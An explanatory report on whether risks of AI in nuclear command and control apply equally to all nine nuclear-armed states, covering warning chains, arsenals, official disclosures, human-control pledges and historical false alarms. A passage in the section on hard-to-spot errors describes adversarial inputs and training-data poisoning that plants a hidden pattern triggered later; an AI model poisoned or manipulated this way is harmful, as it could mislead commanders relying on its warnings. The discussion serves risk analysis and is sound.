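# Whether findings about AI in nuclear command and control hold for every nuclear-armed state

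## What does it mean to say that the risks of AI in nuclear command are the same everywhere?

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the set of functions by which a country's leaders assess a threat, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and direct or restrain their nuclear forces. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people that carry out those functions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means. The US Department of Defense divides the work into five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, directing forces, and managing forces, which covers training, deployment and maintenance. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) explains that the American system must always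 be able to carry out a president's order to launch but never allow a launch without one, and that these two demands conflict.

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and artificial intelligence (AI) is entering the systems that support those weapons. Most public analysis of the dangers concerns the United States. Some authors think the findings apply to every nuclear-armed state, because the technology and the habits of the people who use it are much the same everywhere. Others think nobody can judge the danger without knowing what weapons a state has, how quickly it could fire them and who gives the order.

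### From a sensor to a launch crew

In this debate, AI mostly means machine learning, a way of programming a computer by giving it data instead of explicit instructions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin 2025) describes two phases, training and inference. During training, the computer adjusts a very large set of internal numbers, called parameters, until they capture patterns in data such as radar readings, photographs or text. During inference, it applies those parameters to new data to produce a prediction or a label. People generally cannot work out an understandable rule from the parameters, so an operator has no good way to find out how the model reached its answer. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are machine-learning systems trained on a huge body of text to produce text in reply to a request.

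Following a single warning through the American system, the best documented of the nine, shows where such software could be used. Suppose another country fires an intercontinental missile, which can reach the United States in less than thirty minutes. Infrared satellites detect the rocket's heat within minutes of lift-off. Later in the flight, radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain track the missile. US practice requires dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* defines as the use of two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar.

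Early warning is one of the areas where machine learning is most likely to be used. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect models to look for patterns that separate a real threat from normal activity, and to combine readings from several sensors into one assessment (sensor fusion). If this works, commanders will get fewer false alarms and faster confirmation. Someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough to raise an alert. The Nautilus Institute (2026) studied a redacted Strategic Command instruction on missile warning and found that, for warnings within a region, US doctrine accepts possible false warnings to gain time. The balance between false alarms and late ones is therefore partly a policy choice, and another country's commanders may choose differently.

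Analysts then compare the alarm with intelligence about what the other side has been doing. AI used outside the nuclear system can affect this stage. Shanahan's examples are the image-recognition models of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and language models that staff use to frame a problem or analyse a mission. The models' outputs may be included in an assessment that a nuclear commander later relies on, and Shanahan warns that the commander may not know AI contributed to it.

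If the alarm still stands, the president confers urgently with the defense secretary, the country's most senior military officer and other commanders. They describe and assess the possible attack and explain the options, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). The relevant software at this stage is decision support, which calculates where and when each incoming weapon will land and sets out possible responses. An AI version could also recommend a course of action. Most of the planning that produces the options happens long before any crisis. AI could help with that planning, for instance by working out flight paths for cruise missiles or re-ranking targets as intelligence changes.

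Only the president has the authority to order the use of US nuclear weapons. The order travels as an emergency action message, which tells crews in missile silos, submarines and bombers what to do and lets them confirm that it is genuine. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so the navy broadcasts to submarines at very low frequencies. Aircraft can relay messages if an attack destroys the ground stations, and software could help to find a working route through a damaged network. The system is still needed after a launch order, and *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2019) includes lasting control over whatever forces survive among the system's functions. On ordinary days, a model might simply predict which missile part will fail next, so that a technician can replace it in time.

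A mistake would do far more harm in some of these uses than in others. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide to launch, and considers autocomplete in a staff officer's word processor no cause for concern. The debate is about the uses between these extremes. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) report that AI already contributes to the development and operation of many NC3 systems, and that analysts assume its main role is in support work such as maintenance and training simulators. Secrecy makes it hard to say more, and practice varies from state to state.

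### The nine states

The arsenals behind these command systems differ greatly in size. Kristensen and Korda, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), give the following estimates for January 2026.

| State | Warheads available for use | Of these, deployed | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 5,042 |
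| China | 620 | 34 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 280 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 12 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | none or negligible | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | none or negligible | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | none or negligible | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 4,012 | 12,187 |

Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The rest are in storage and would need some preparation before use. The deployed figures for China and India are especially uncertain.

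### The dispute

*On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (Rautenbach, 2022) attributes the danger mainly to the technology. Machine-learning systems can do very well in the laboratory and then fail when conditions change slightly. Much of the data for training a nuclear system has to come from simulation, because there is almost no record of nuclear attack. Decision-makers who expect the software to work may also accept a wrong answer that looks accurate. At least the argument about training data applies to all nine nuclear-armed states, since none has a stock of real attacks to train on.

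Rautenbach's research that year nevertheless covered only the United States, Britain, France and Israel, a choice Rautenbach defended on three grounds. First, command systems differ between powers, and Rautenbach was best placed to examine the Western ones. Second, the problems arise from the technology itself and its effect on the relationship between people and machines, so they are not specific to any state and omitting the others matters little. Third, although cooperation may be preferable, a state that acts alone can still improve safety for everyone, so advice aimed mainly at Washington is still useful.

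Only the claim about technology and people gives any reason to extend the findings to other states. The point about expertise is, if anything, a reason not to extend them, because it includes the concession that the systems differ. The point about acting alone could be true even if the risks in Pakistan looked nothing like those in the United States, because a safer American system is good for Pakistan whatever Pakistan does. The omission is also large, since on SIPRI's figures the five states outside Rautenbach's scope hold about 5,440 of the world's 9,745 usable warheads, or 56 per cent.

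Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, proposes five principles for policymakers, one of which is hard to reconcile with leaving those states out. Under that principle, nobody should weigh the risks and benefits of AI in nuclear command apart from the rest of a nation's nuclear posture, meaning its forces, command arrangements, doctrine and strategic priorities.

Lin gives the example of missiles in fixed silos. An enemy knows where the silos are and might destroy them in a first strike, which creates pressure to launch on warning, that is, to fire after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. If the report is wrong, the launch starts a nuclear war by mistake. AI might help by resolving conflicting signals faster, or it might make false reports more likely. If the state gave up its silo-based missiles, false reports would be less dangerous, even with the same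 software and error rate, because the state would no longer have those missiles to save. Lin takes no side on whether the United States should scrap its silos, and uses the example only to show that a change in forces can change the risk from AI.

Saltini and colleagues support the same view on engineering grounds. They find that NC3 varies greatly between states in scale, doctrine, civilian oversight, geography and technology, and conclude that each state has its own risk profile. This inference is reasonable, but they do not measure the profiles, and systems that differ in design may be equally safe.

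The posture principle also has limits, some of which Lin's own article shows. Its points about machine learning, that bad data produces bad results and that a statistical pattern does not reveal a cause, hold in any country. The article discusses an accident in November 1979, when a training tape ended up in a working US warning computer and set off a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI assigned to combine all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. A realistic exercise tape supplies the same data as a real attack, so only someone who can look beyond the sensors can catch the error. This reasoning would apply equally to a Russian or Chinese warning centre that used AI in that way.

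### Three questions in place of one

Rautenbach and Lin can therefore both be right, because "the risks are the same" combines three separate claims. The first is that the same cause would produce the same kind of error in another state's system. The second is that the error would be just as likely to lead to the use of nuclear weapons there, and would do as much damage. The third is that a measure that makes one state safer would also work in another.

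A smoke detector shows how a device can fail in the same way in different places while the size of the risk and the best remedy vary. Suppose that a certain model goes off whenever steam reaches it, whether in a family kitchen or a hospital. The family opens a window and carries on cooking, but a hospital that evacuates its intensive-care ward for nothing may lose a patient. As a remedy, the hospital can tell a nurse to look for flames before anyone moves a bed. That rule would also suit the kitchen, but it would be a poor one for a fireworks warehouse, where people might need that time to get out.

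A fair test of whether AI fails in the same ways in every nuclear-armed state compares states that use it for the same job. A state can suffer an AI sensor-fusion error only if it has several sensors and uses AI to combine their data. A state with no warning satellites will not have a model that misreads data from them, although its analysts may still get a bad summary from a language model.

A finding about AI software can be true of two states even if one is a hundred times more likely to launch by mistake. The yearly chance of a mistaken launch is approximately the number of serious false alarms in a year, multiplied by the share that get past human checks, multiplied by the share of those on which leaders act before someone finds the mistake. Suppose two states use identical software, and each has one serious false alarm every ten years, with a one in ten chance that it gets past the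 checks. In the state that plans to fire quickly, leaders would act on one in a hundred of the remaining alarms, so the yearly chance of a mistaken launch is one in 10,000. In the state that plans to wait, they would act on one in ten thousand, so the chance is one in a million. These figures are invented, and in a real crisis the three factors would affect one another, since frightened people check less carefully.

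The advice also varies in how widely it applies. Rautenbach recommends giving leaders more time, either by moving away from launch on warning or by taking silo-based missiles off alert, and also suggests training operators to keep a healthy scepticism towards AI. Any of the nine states could adopt the training, but only a state that keeps silo-based missiles on alert can take them off it. Lin offers a checklist for judging which uses of AI carry less risk. Its criteria include whether mistakes would have minor consequences, whether people can test the output against a known truth, whether the rest of the system can run without the AI, and whether humans have adequate time to review the output. Any state could use this checklist, but the answer about review time will depend on how far away the enemy's missiles are and whether the state means to fire before they land.

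## What is known about AI in each state's nuclear forces?

For most of the nine nuclear-armed states, nobody outside government knows for certain whether nuclear command uses AI to combine sensor data or for any other task. The public evidence consists of official statements, contracts, technical papers, press reports and a good deal of inference, and far more of it concerns the United States than any other state.

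The most detailed recent comparison is Saalman (2026), *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for SIPRI. Saalman began with what each government has published about its nuclear command structure and about military AI. Where this gave little detail, she turned to technical, media and industry reports on particular weapons and equipment. She sorted these reports by what the AI does, such as guiding a missile, analysing images or predicting when a part will fail. This allows a comparison of the three governments even though they disclose very different amounts.

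Saalman chose the systems with the strongest potential for AI and the functions that AI probably improves, and acknowledges that AI's exact role is often unclear. As a result, an entry in the survey may rest on a signed contract or on little more than the idea that AI would be useful there.

The entries also vary in how closely they relate to NC3. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* treats weapons, delivery systems, the platforms that carry them and the command infrastructure as one nuclear enterprise, but only the command infrastructure is NC3. An analysis published by the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, similarly distinguishes AI that helps commanders make decisions from onboard AI that guides a weapon. Faulty guidance may cause a missile to hit the wrong place, but it will not lead a president to believe that an attack is under way.

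### China, India and the United States

The best-documented American uses concern the weapons themselves. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, published an AI strategy in March 2024. It covers designing and manufacturing components, comparing inspection data with computer simulations, and checking the condition of the stockpile. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it would supply its models to the US national laboratories, where up to 15,000 scientists would have access to them, partly for work on nuclear weapons security. The Air Force uses uncrewed vehicles to inspect the surfaces of B-52 bombers, which makes maintenance faster and safer.

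The American evidence on NC3 itself consists mainly of plans. Saalman names several Air Force communications programmes in which AI may have a role, including a very-low-frequency receiver, terminals for aircrews and the system for presidential voice conferences. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command "will use" AI to speed up human decision-making. He also spoke of a need to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear systems architecture. Both phrases suggest that much of the adoption had yet to happen.

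Saalman found no explicit mention of AI on the US Trident II submarine missile. The US land-based missile, the Minuteman III, has sophisticated guidance that does not learn or adapt as an AI system would. Saalman infers that the B-2 bomber probably uses AI, because the B-52 appears to use it and the B-2 needs similar capabilities.

China has published much less about its command system. Its November 2025 white paper listed early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities it is building. Saalman relies largely on outside analysts to describe the system's structure. They describe a growing network of radars and warning satellites, and a chain of command that probably runs directly from the Central Military Commission in Beijing to the nuclear launch units. Saalman expects AI to help this system sift data and pass on warnings quickly. This expectation is reasonable,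 but it doesn't show that China already uses such software.

The Chinese evidence closest to NC3 concerns research. A state-owned missile maker, the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, began work in 2015 on using deep learning (machine learning with many layers of artificial neurons) to recognise targets, and on combining data from several radars. The Chinese air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly developed AI to predict the course of hypersonic missiles. Both projects bear directly on missile warning, but neither is evidence that Chinese officers on duty now use such systems.

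Chinese procurement records are firmer evidence, but they show only that the military bought AI, not that the nuclear forces use it. In 2020, units of the Chinese armed forces ordered AI-based software to detect cyberattacks, analyse satellite images and coordinate groups of drones. For nuclear-capable weapons, the survey again describes only possible uses. Pattern recognition would help the DF-26 missile to strike moving ships, and the H-6N and H-20 bombers may have automated decision aids.

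The one clear statement Saalman found about AI and India's nuclear-capable missiles concerns their production. In February 2025, the director of India's Defence Research and Development Laboratory said the laboratory was using AI to streamline missile production, including the Agni and Prithvi series. The other evidence is less direct. Saalman suggests that India's ageing Mirage 2000 aircraft may contain some AI because France has added it to its own Mirages. An Indian company also sells an AI-based anti-drone system that can protect nuclear sites but has no role in launch decisions.

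The Indian government says almost nothing about AI in nuclear command. A long Ministry of Defence report on military AI from July 2022 covers autonomous weapons, surveillance, logistics and much else but never uses the word "nuclear". Indian officials whom Saalman interviewed in 2018 refused to discuss the connection. Reports of Indian-led AI summits that mentioned the lessons of nuclear disarmament have since disappeared from the internet.

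Saalman concludes that official disclosure is greatest in the United States, with China a distant second and India behind both. Saalman thinks technical and industry reports offset this imbalance and give diplomats something specific to discuss. These reports are more useful for aircraft and missiles than for NC3, because trade journalists can photograph a new drone at an air show, whereas the software in a nuclear warning centre is not put on display.

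Even the United States has published less detail about AI in its nuclear forces than the volume of its material suggests. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, ranks it as the most transparent of the five states she examined, yet says that no specific official source ties AI to the nuclear domain. That claim is too strong, since the warhead agency's strategy and Cotton's testimony both make that link. It is much closer to true of working NC3 software, for which the government has published intentions and principles but few details.

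### Russia, the United Kingdom and France

The main comparative source for the other three large or medium-sized arsenals is now three years old. In 2023 the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, commissioned reviews of Chinese, French, Russian and British writing on AI and nuclear decisions, and did its own research on the United States. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, combined the results in a table covering five functions: early warning, intelligence and surveillance, decision support, targeting, and secure communications. For each state, the table separates official views on the value of AI from those of experts.

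Official sources appear under all five functions for the United States and France, under three for Britain and China, and under none for Russia. These counts do not rank the states by openness, because the table records where people see a use for AI, not where a state has installed it. The French entries draw on a review by Fayet (2023), *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, which found that no official French document deals directly with AI in NC3. The official French sources in the table discuss military AI in general. France even has an entry under early warning, although Fayet notes that it has no early warning system.

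Saltini also reports that nuclear-weapon states have already put AI into NC3, but "AI" here includes rule-based programs, in which engineers write out the instructions. The United States and the Soviet Union began using such programs during the Cold War for jobs such as missile targeting and planning the logistics of launch orders. Saltini stresses that they have little in common with today's deep-learning models. A finding about how neural networks fail would not apply to a state that uses only rule-based programs from the 1980s.

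Fayet gives several reasons why the French say little about AI in nuclear forces. Few French researchers work on nuclear strategy, many regard the technology as too immature for a serious debate, and officials prefer not to complicate the doctrine of deterrence. Another reason is that nuclear strategy belongs to the president and the president's personal military staff, so it was outside the remit of the military body that wrote France's general concept for AI. Fayet thinks the programme that certifies French warheads by computer simulation probably uses AI tools.

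In February 2025, the British Ministry of Defence answered a parliamentary question about work on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (*Nuclear Weapons*, 2025). The minister said that long-standing policy ruled out any detailed discussion, that research into the risks was under way, and that only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons. In May, another member asked whether AI had supported routine nuclear operations or nuclear policy. The ministry replied that routine operations met the highest standards and again mentioned the research.

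Saltini (2023), in *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, found that earlier British documents discussed AI-enabled weapons in general but did not explore the use of AI in nuclear systems. Independent British experts said much more about it. Most expected AI to have little effect on NC3 in the short term because the algorithms were too unpredictable, and one source argued that ordinary rule-based software would be enough for any further automation.

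Outsiders studying AI in Russia's nuclear forces depend heavily on military journals. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) drew on them for early warning, the command of nuclear forces and supporting tasks, and on international relations journals for strategic stability. The two kinds of journal seldom share writers. One of the study's more concrete examples is a maintenance tool, like many of the American examples. It is a model for identifying which symptoms matter most in diagnosing faults in Strategic Missile Forces equipment.

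The Russian experts in Saltini's table describe AI as already in use to guard fixed and mobile sites and patrol routes, and to support day-to-day decisions. They also see possible uses in planning retaliation and even in the semi-automatic transmission of launch orders. These last two uses are proposals by writers whose influence on the Russian general staff is hard to judge.

Fox News reported that Samuel Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, believes adding AI to nuclear command is at the top of Russia's list of goals, but this is an outsider's reading of official remarks. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* covers Russia's long effort to automate the command of its forces and weapons in general, which is better documented. Russia might well apply experience from that effort to its nuclear forces, but a drone unit's use of an automated command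 system in Ukraine does not show that it has done so.

### Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

Neither comparative project covers Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. SIPRI estimates that they had about 170, 90 and 60 warheads respectively in January 2026, or 320 in total. The European project covered the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and Saalman chose three countries. The gap therefore reflects the design of the studies, and does not show that Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have kept AI out of their nuclear forces or have never mentioned the subject.

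At least two of the three states will probably disclose little. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it is unlikely to publish a policy on the software that helps to command them. North Korea publishes what suits its leadership, and outsiders have few ways to check it. Based on these surveys, any specific statement about AI in the nuclear command of these three states is a guess.

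### What governments mean by human control

Several governments have promised to keep humans in control, but their positions are hard to compare. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) found limited clarity on both national positions and the terms used. A human "in the loop" must act before a system can proceed, while a human "on the loop" usually supervises, and can stop, a system that can proceed alone. Governments have also used "human control", "meaningful human control" and "human judgement" without agreeing on how they differ.

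The official wordings differ most in which steps they cover.

| State | Official wording | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for all critical actions (2022, repeated in March 2025) | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions |
| United Kingdom | "Human political control" at all times (2022, repeated in March 2026) | Authority over the weapons |
| France | Human involvement in all critical actions (joint paper with the US and UK) | Informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
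| China | Human control of "relevant weapons systems" (November 2025) | Undefined |
| India | Human judgement and oversight of autonomous weapons (May 2025) | No mention of nuclear weapons |
| Russia | No comparable official statement as of February 2025 | None |

The American promise to keep a person in the loop comes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the warnings and analysis that reach the president. But someone still has to decide which actions are critical, and a person can be in the loop while only approving what appears on the screen.

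It is also unclear whether this is still policy. The Trump administration published no posture review in 2025, but Cotton repeated the 2022 sentence almost word for word to the Senate two months after President Trump took office. Saalman found in February 2026 that nobody had explicitly overturned it. Nothing had been published in its place by then, so it is the last known American position.

The Pentagon uses a different standard for conventional weapons. A January 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and deliberately avoids the word "loop". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped to draft it, says that "loop" wrongly implies that someone can supervise a weapon from launch to impact. An aircraft that can carry either conventional or nuclear bombs may therefore come under either standard, depending on which type it is carrying.

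The wording of Britain's commitment to political control has barely changed since 2022. The latest version is in the Ministry of Defence's *Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an answer of 2 March to a question about safeguards on AI in the submarine force. The commitment establishes who is in charge, but it would allow software to do most of the warning and analysis, provided that the prime minister still took the decision. Britain has also accepted broader language. Saltini cites a working paper that Britain, France and the United States submitted to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits all three to human involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

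China's wording on human control of weapons has shifted between general and specific. In a 2021 paper for the United Nations, it said that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control", without specifying which systems were relevant. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, China's arms control white paper returned to "relevant weapons systems". Saalman takes this as a sign of continuing ambiguity and possible change.

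The change is not necessarily a retreat. China did not withdraw the 2024 statement, and a document on military AI in general may have reused the standard phrase from 2021. Nuclear weapons could easily count as relevant systems. But the phrase is also weaker than the American wording because it covers only weapon systems. A program that summarises satellite data for a warning centre is not ordinarily considered a weapon system, so China could technically keep this promise while handing over much of the warning process to a machine.

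India's position is narrower still. At United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025, India called human judgement and oversight essential. It defined full autonomy as the absence of a human from the whole sequence of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, and asked that any rules exclude weapons already in use with a human in or on the loop. Software that only advises a commander would fall outside this definition. An official document of 2003 gives the power to authorise nuclear use solely to the Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, but does not cover what information a machine may provide to the council before it meets. Retired Indian officers have called for human oversight of AI in nuclear systems, but the government has not publicly taken up the idea.

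Russia has not matched the three-power wording, according to Saltini, although Russian experts broadly agree that human judgement will remain central. Bendett (2023), in *Russian military debates AI development and use*, reports that the Russian defence ministry takes a human-in-the-loop approach to research on military AI in general. Neither that general approach nor the lack of a specific nuclear commitment establishes whether Russia plans to automate nuclear launch.

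All these statements are easiest to compare on the final order to use nuclear weapons, where few governments would want to admit to anything but human control. Shanahan argues that agreement on this point draws attention away from the harder problem that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. The joint American, British and French language covers the supply of information, but China's and India's statements do not clearly cover it.

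### What the open state can reveal about the others

More AI uses are publicly known for the United States than for any other state, but this does not mean that it uses the most AI. Suppose one state uses AI for ten nuclear tasks and discloses nine, while another uses it for twenty and discloses two. A researcher who counts public examples will conclude that the first state is more than four times as dependent on AI, when it is actually half as dependent. These numbers are invented, but the surveys cannot rule out a distortion of this size, because nobody outside the governments knows what share of AI uses is public.

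The silence of Britain, France and India is a poor guide to how much AI their nuclear forces use, because each would have the same reason to keep quiet whether it used a great deal or none. Britain says nothing because of a general policy on nuclear command. French military planners say nothing because the president's staff handle the subject, and Indian envoys have simply declined to talk.

Some of the evidence on less open states is also second-hand. The suggestion that India's Mirages contain AI is based on what France did to its own. Chinese academic writing discusses many of the dangers that worry Americans, including false data, faster escalation and threats to retaliatory forces, but Saalman points out that the Chinese authors draw on Western writings and study American systems closely. If a Chinese professor repeats a warning from an American report on automation, an analyst who cites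 both as separate confirmation has counted one source twice. The professor may well be right, but we learn little from the agreement about the software in Chinese command posts.

The observable evidence is fairly limited. The United States applies AI to its warheads and aircraft and has said that it wants more AI in nuclear command. Chinese institutions have researched uses that would suit missile warning, and an Indian laboratory uses AI to make missiles. Britain, France, China and India have published specific statements about human control. Even the American record does not show whether operators follow such statements in a crisis, because the surveys rest on public documents and contain no test results from working nuclear systems.

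More specific claims about another state's NC3 are largely extrapolation, though some are much safer than others. Several states probably use machine learning for maintenance, since most states with complicated missiles would want to predict part failures. The case that states use AI in missile warning is weaker. For the United States it rests on declared plans, and for China on research and the obvious value of speed.

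## Which technical failures would appear in any state's system?

Engineers train neural networks the same way in Beijing, Moscow and Washington. A government can decide who reads a model's answers and what happens next, but its doctrine doesn't affect how the model learns. This is the best reason to expect the same technical failures in every nuclear-armed state. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for new safety reviews in all of them for a similar reason. Past reviews assumed that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately, and both assumptions may be wrong for AI.

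Much missile warning still uses older methods. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes systems in which rule-based programs identify a launch and its path, and people then check the result. It also reports that NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, has a tool called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Rule-based programs avoid the failures peculiar to machine learning, but they don't prevent false alarms, which the United States experienced in 1979 and 1980.

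### An attack that nobody has recorded

A warning model has to distinguish a nuclear attack from everything else that sets off a sensor. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a US Senate investigation, covers January 1979 to June 1980, when no attack occurred. In that period, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences after sensors picked something up or operators reconfigured the sensors, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America.

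Engineers could use such a record to measure how often a model raises a false alarm, but not how often it would miss an attack. For that, they have to simulate attacks, including flight paths, heat and radar echoes. SCSP (2025), a US think tank on technology and security, proposed a strategic-warning platform that would add synthetic data to real data and run thousands of simulations of how a conflict might begin. If a model detected all of 300 simulated attacks, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that it would miss fewer than about one in a hundred attacks of that kind. This result does not extend to a real attack, which may look nothing like the simulated ones. A state with more money could run more simulations, but it would still have no real attack to check them against.

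Sunlight and hot ground can also cause false signals, and they affect an infrared sensor the same way whoever owns it. Hart and Goldwater found that natural phenomena in the air and on the ground could give infrared signals like those of a missile. It was a continuing problem to make the satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming the system with false signals. Civilian engineers still face this problem. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) lists sun glint and hot surfaces among the false positives that fire-detection software has to filter out. According to *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* (2025), false signals had until then prevented operators from fully automating the search for gas plumes.

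Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data in use, is a related problem. The patterns that the model learned may no longer apply, yet the software keeps running and gives no error message. Similar mistakes happened before machine learning. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Engineers can write a rule to filter out such echoes once they know about them, but they cannot list in advance everything that a war would change, which might include jamming, smoke, damaged radars and missiles that the enemy has never tested.

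Current models can be sensitive to changes much smaller than the shift from peacetime to war. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that how well AI marks agreed with human ones depended on the model, the wording of its instructions and the institution, so a good result at one university was weak evidence about another. A nuclear state has to use peacetime tests to predict how a model will perform in war.

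### Wrong answers that are hard to spot

A model's confidence score measures how well an input fits the patterns the model has learned, not how likely its answer is to be right. A simple classifier with only two labels, attack and no attack, must split its confidence between them even when the input resembles neither.

Forecasting tests give a rough idea of how well current models judge their own certainty. They often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 60 per cent chance to an event that never happens scores 0.36, while one who gives it 95 per cent scores about 0.90. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the best language model averaged 0.161, against 0.084 for a community of human forecasters. Overconfidence may explain only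 part of that gap, since a forecaster with poor information also scores badly.

Engineers can reduce a model's overconfidence by calibration. They compare its confidence scores with what actually happened and adjust them until, for example, nine out of ten answers with a score of 90 per cent are right. Calibration requires known outcomes, and for a nuclear attack these come from simulation, so in any country even a precise score depends on what the programmers assumed.

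These errors are harder to catch because the duty officer usually cannot tell why a model raised an alarm. Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that people can recognise a bad output only if they have some known truth to test it against. The Global Challenges Foundation observed in 2026 that military models can perform strongly in tests while their reasoning remains largely hidden. Requiring a human in the loop does not give the officer access to that reasoning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

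An opponent can exploit these weaknesses. An attacker can make a small change to an input, perhaps one invisible to a person, that causes the model to label it differently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a study of AI in software security, warns that an input designed to cause an error in one model can also cause errors in others, so the attacker may not need access to the target. An attacker can also poison a model by planting misleading examples in its training data. The model then learns a false pattern, which may go unnoticed until an input triggers it. Models trained on the same public text can learn the same false pattern.

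Mishra and Reiner list reliable resistance to manipulation among the technical problems that remain difficult. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites this problem and the shortage of training data as reasons no government is likely to let a machine decide on a launch. Strict control of the training data would make it harder to poison, but a warning sensor must accept outside signals, including any a rival chooses to send.

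These failures could occur in any state's system, but they do not prove that AI would make warning worse, because they may be rarer than the mistakes it prevents. Older systems also fail, and not only in the United States. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes how a Soviet system falsely reported an American attack in September 1983, and how the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, took the report for a computer error. The same paper presents the argument that AI could reduce both false positives and false negatives because it can process so much data quickly.

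### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979 a display at NORAD showed a mass missile attack on the United States. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual account, that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls the story of a wrong tape a distortion. It says NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

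The official account from 1979 only partly supports Lin's view that an AI combining all the sensor data would have been fooled. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the incident to President Carter in a memorandum that Odom (1979) passed up through the White House in *NORAD False Alarm*. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but radars that were working normally had detected none, and the warning satellites, which were also working, showed no launches.

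Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed such contradictions in less than a minute because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers. A conference ruled the alarm false in under six minutes. Officers therefore recognised the error mainly from live sensor data, but knowing the political situation also helped. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, there was some scepticism from the beginning because tension with the Soviet Union was low.

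An AI's conclusion would have depended on its connections. If it had received only the output of NORAD's computers, its data would not have revealed the mistake. Its confidence might even have been unusually high, since a model trained on simulated attacks would have received data much like its training data. If it had read the satellites and radars directly, it would have had the same contradictory evidence as the officers, and its designers could have programmed it to withhold an alarm in such a case. Lin's conclusion does hold for an exercise that replaces the data from every sensor at once. Any state could make that mistake, but it is more likely to go unnoticed where all the data reaches commanders by a single route.

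NORAD responded by moving its software tests from the live system to a separate site. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, put the site's cost at $16 million. In the meantime, it was still difficult to keep simulated data separate from real data. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events*, the system treated one simulated target as real in March 1980, during tests at a radar that had not yet entered service, and NORAD called a conference to assess it.

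### The faulty chip of June 1980

At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles on their way from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. Hart and Goldwater explain that the fault was in a device that put warning data into messages for the other command posts, rather than in the sensors or the computers that analysed their data. NORAD sent these messages continuously to check that the lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the space for the number of missiles. A failed chip, worth 46 cents according to the National Security Archive, replaced some of the zeros with twos at random.

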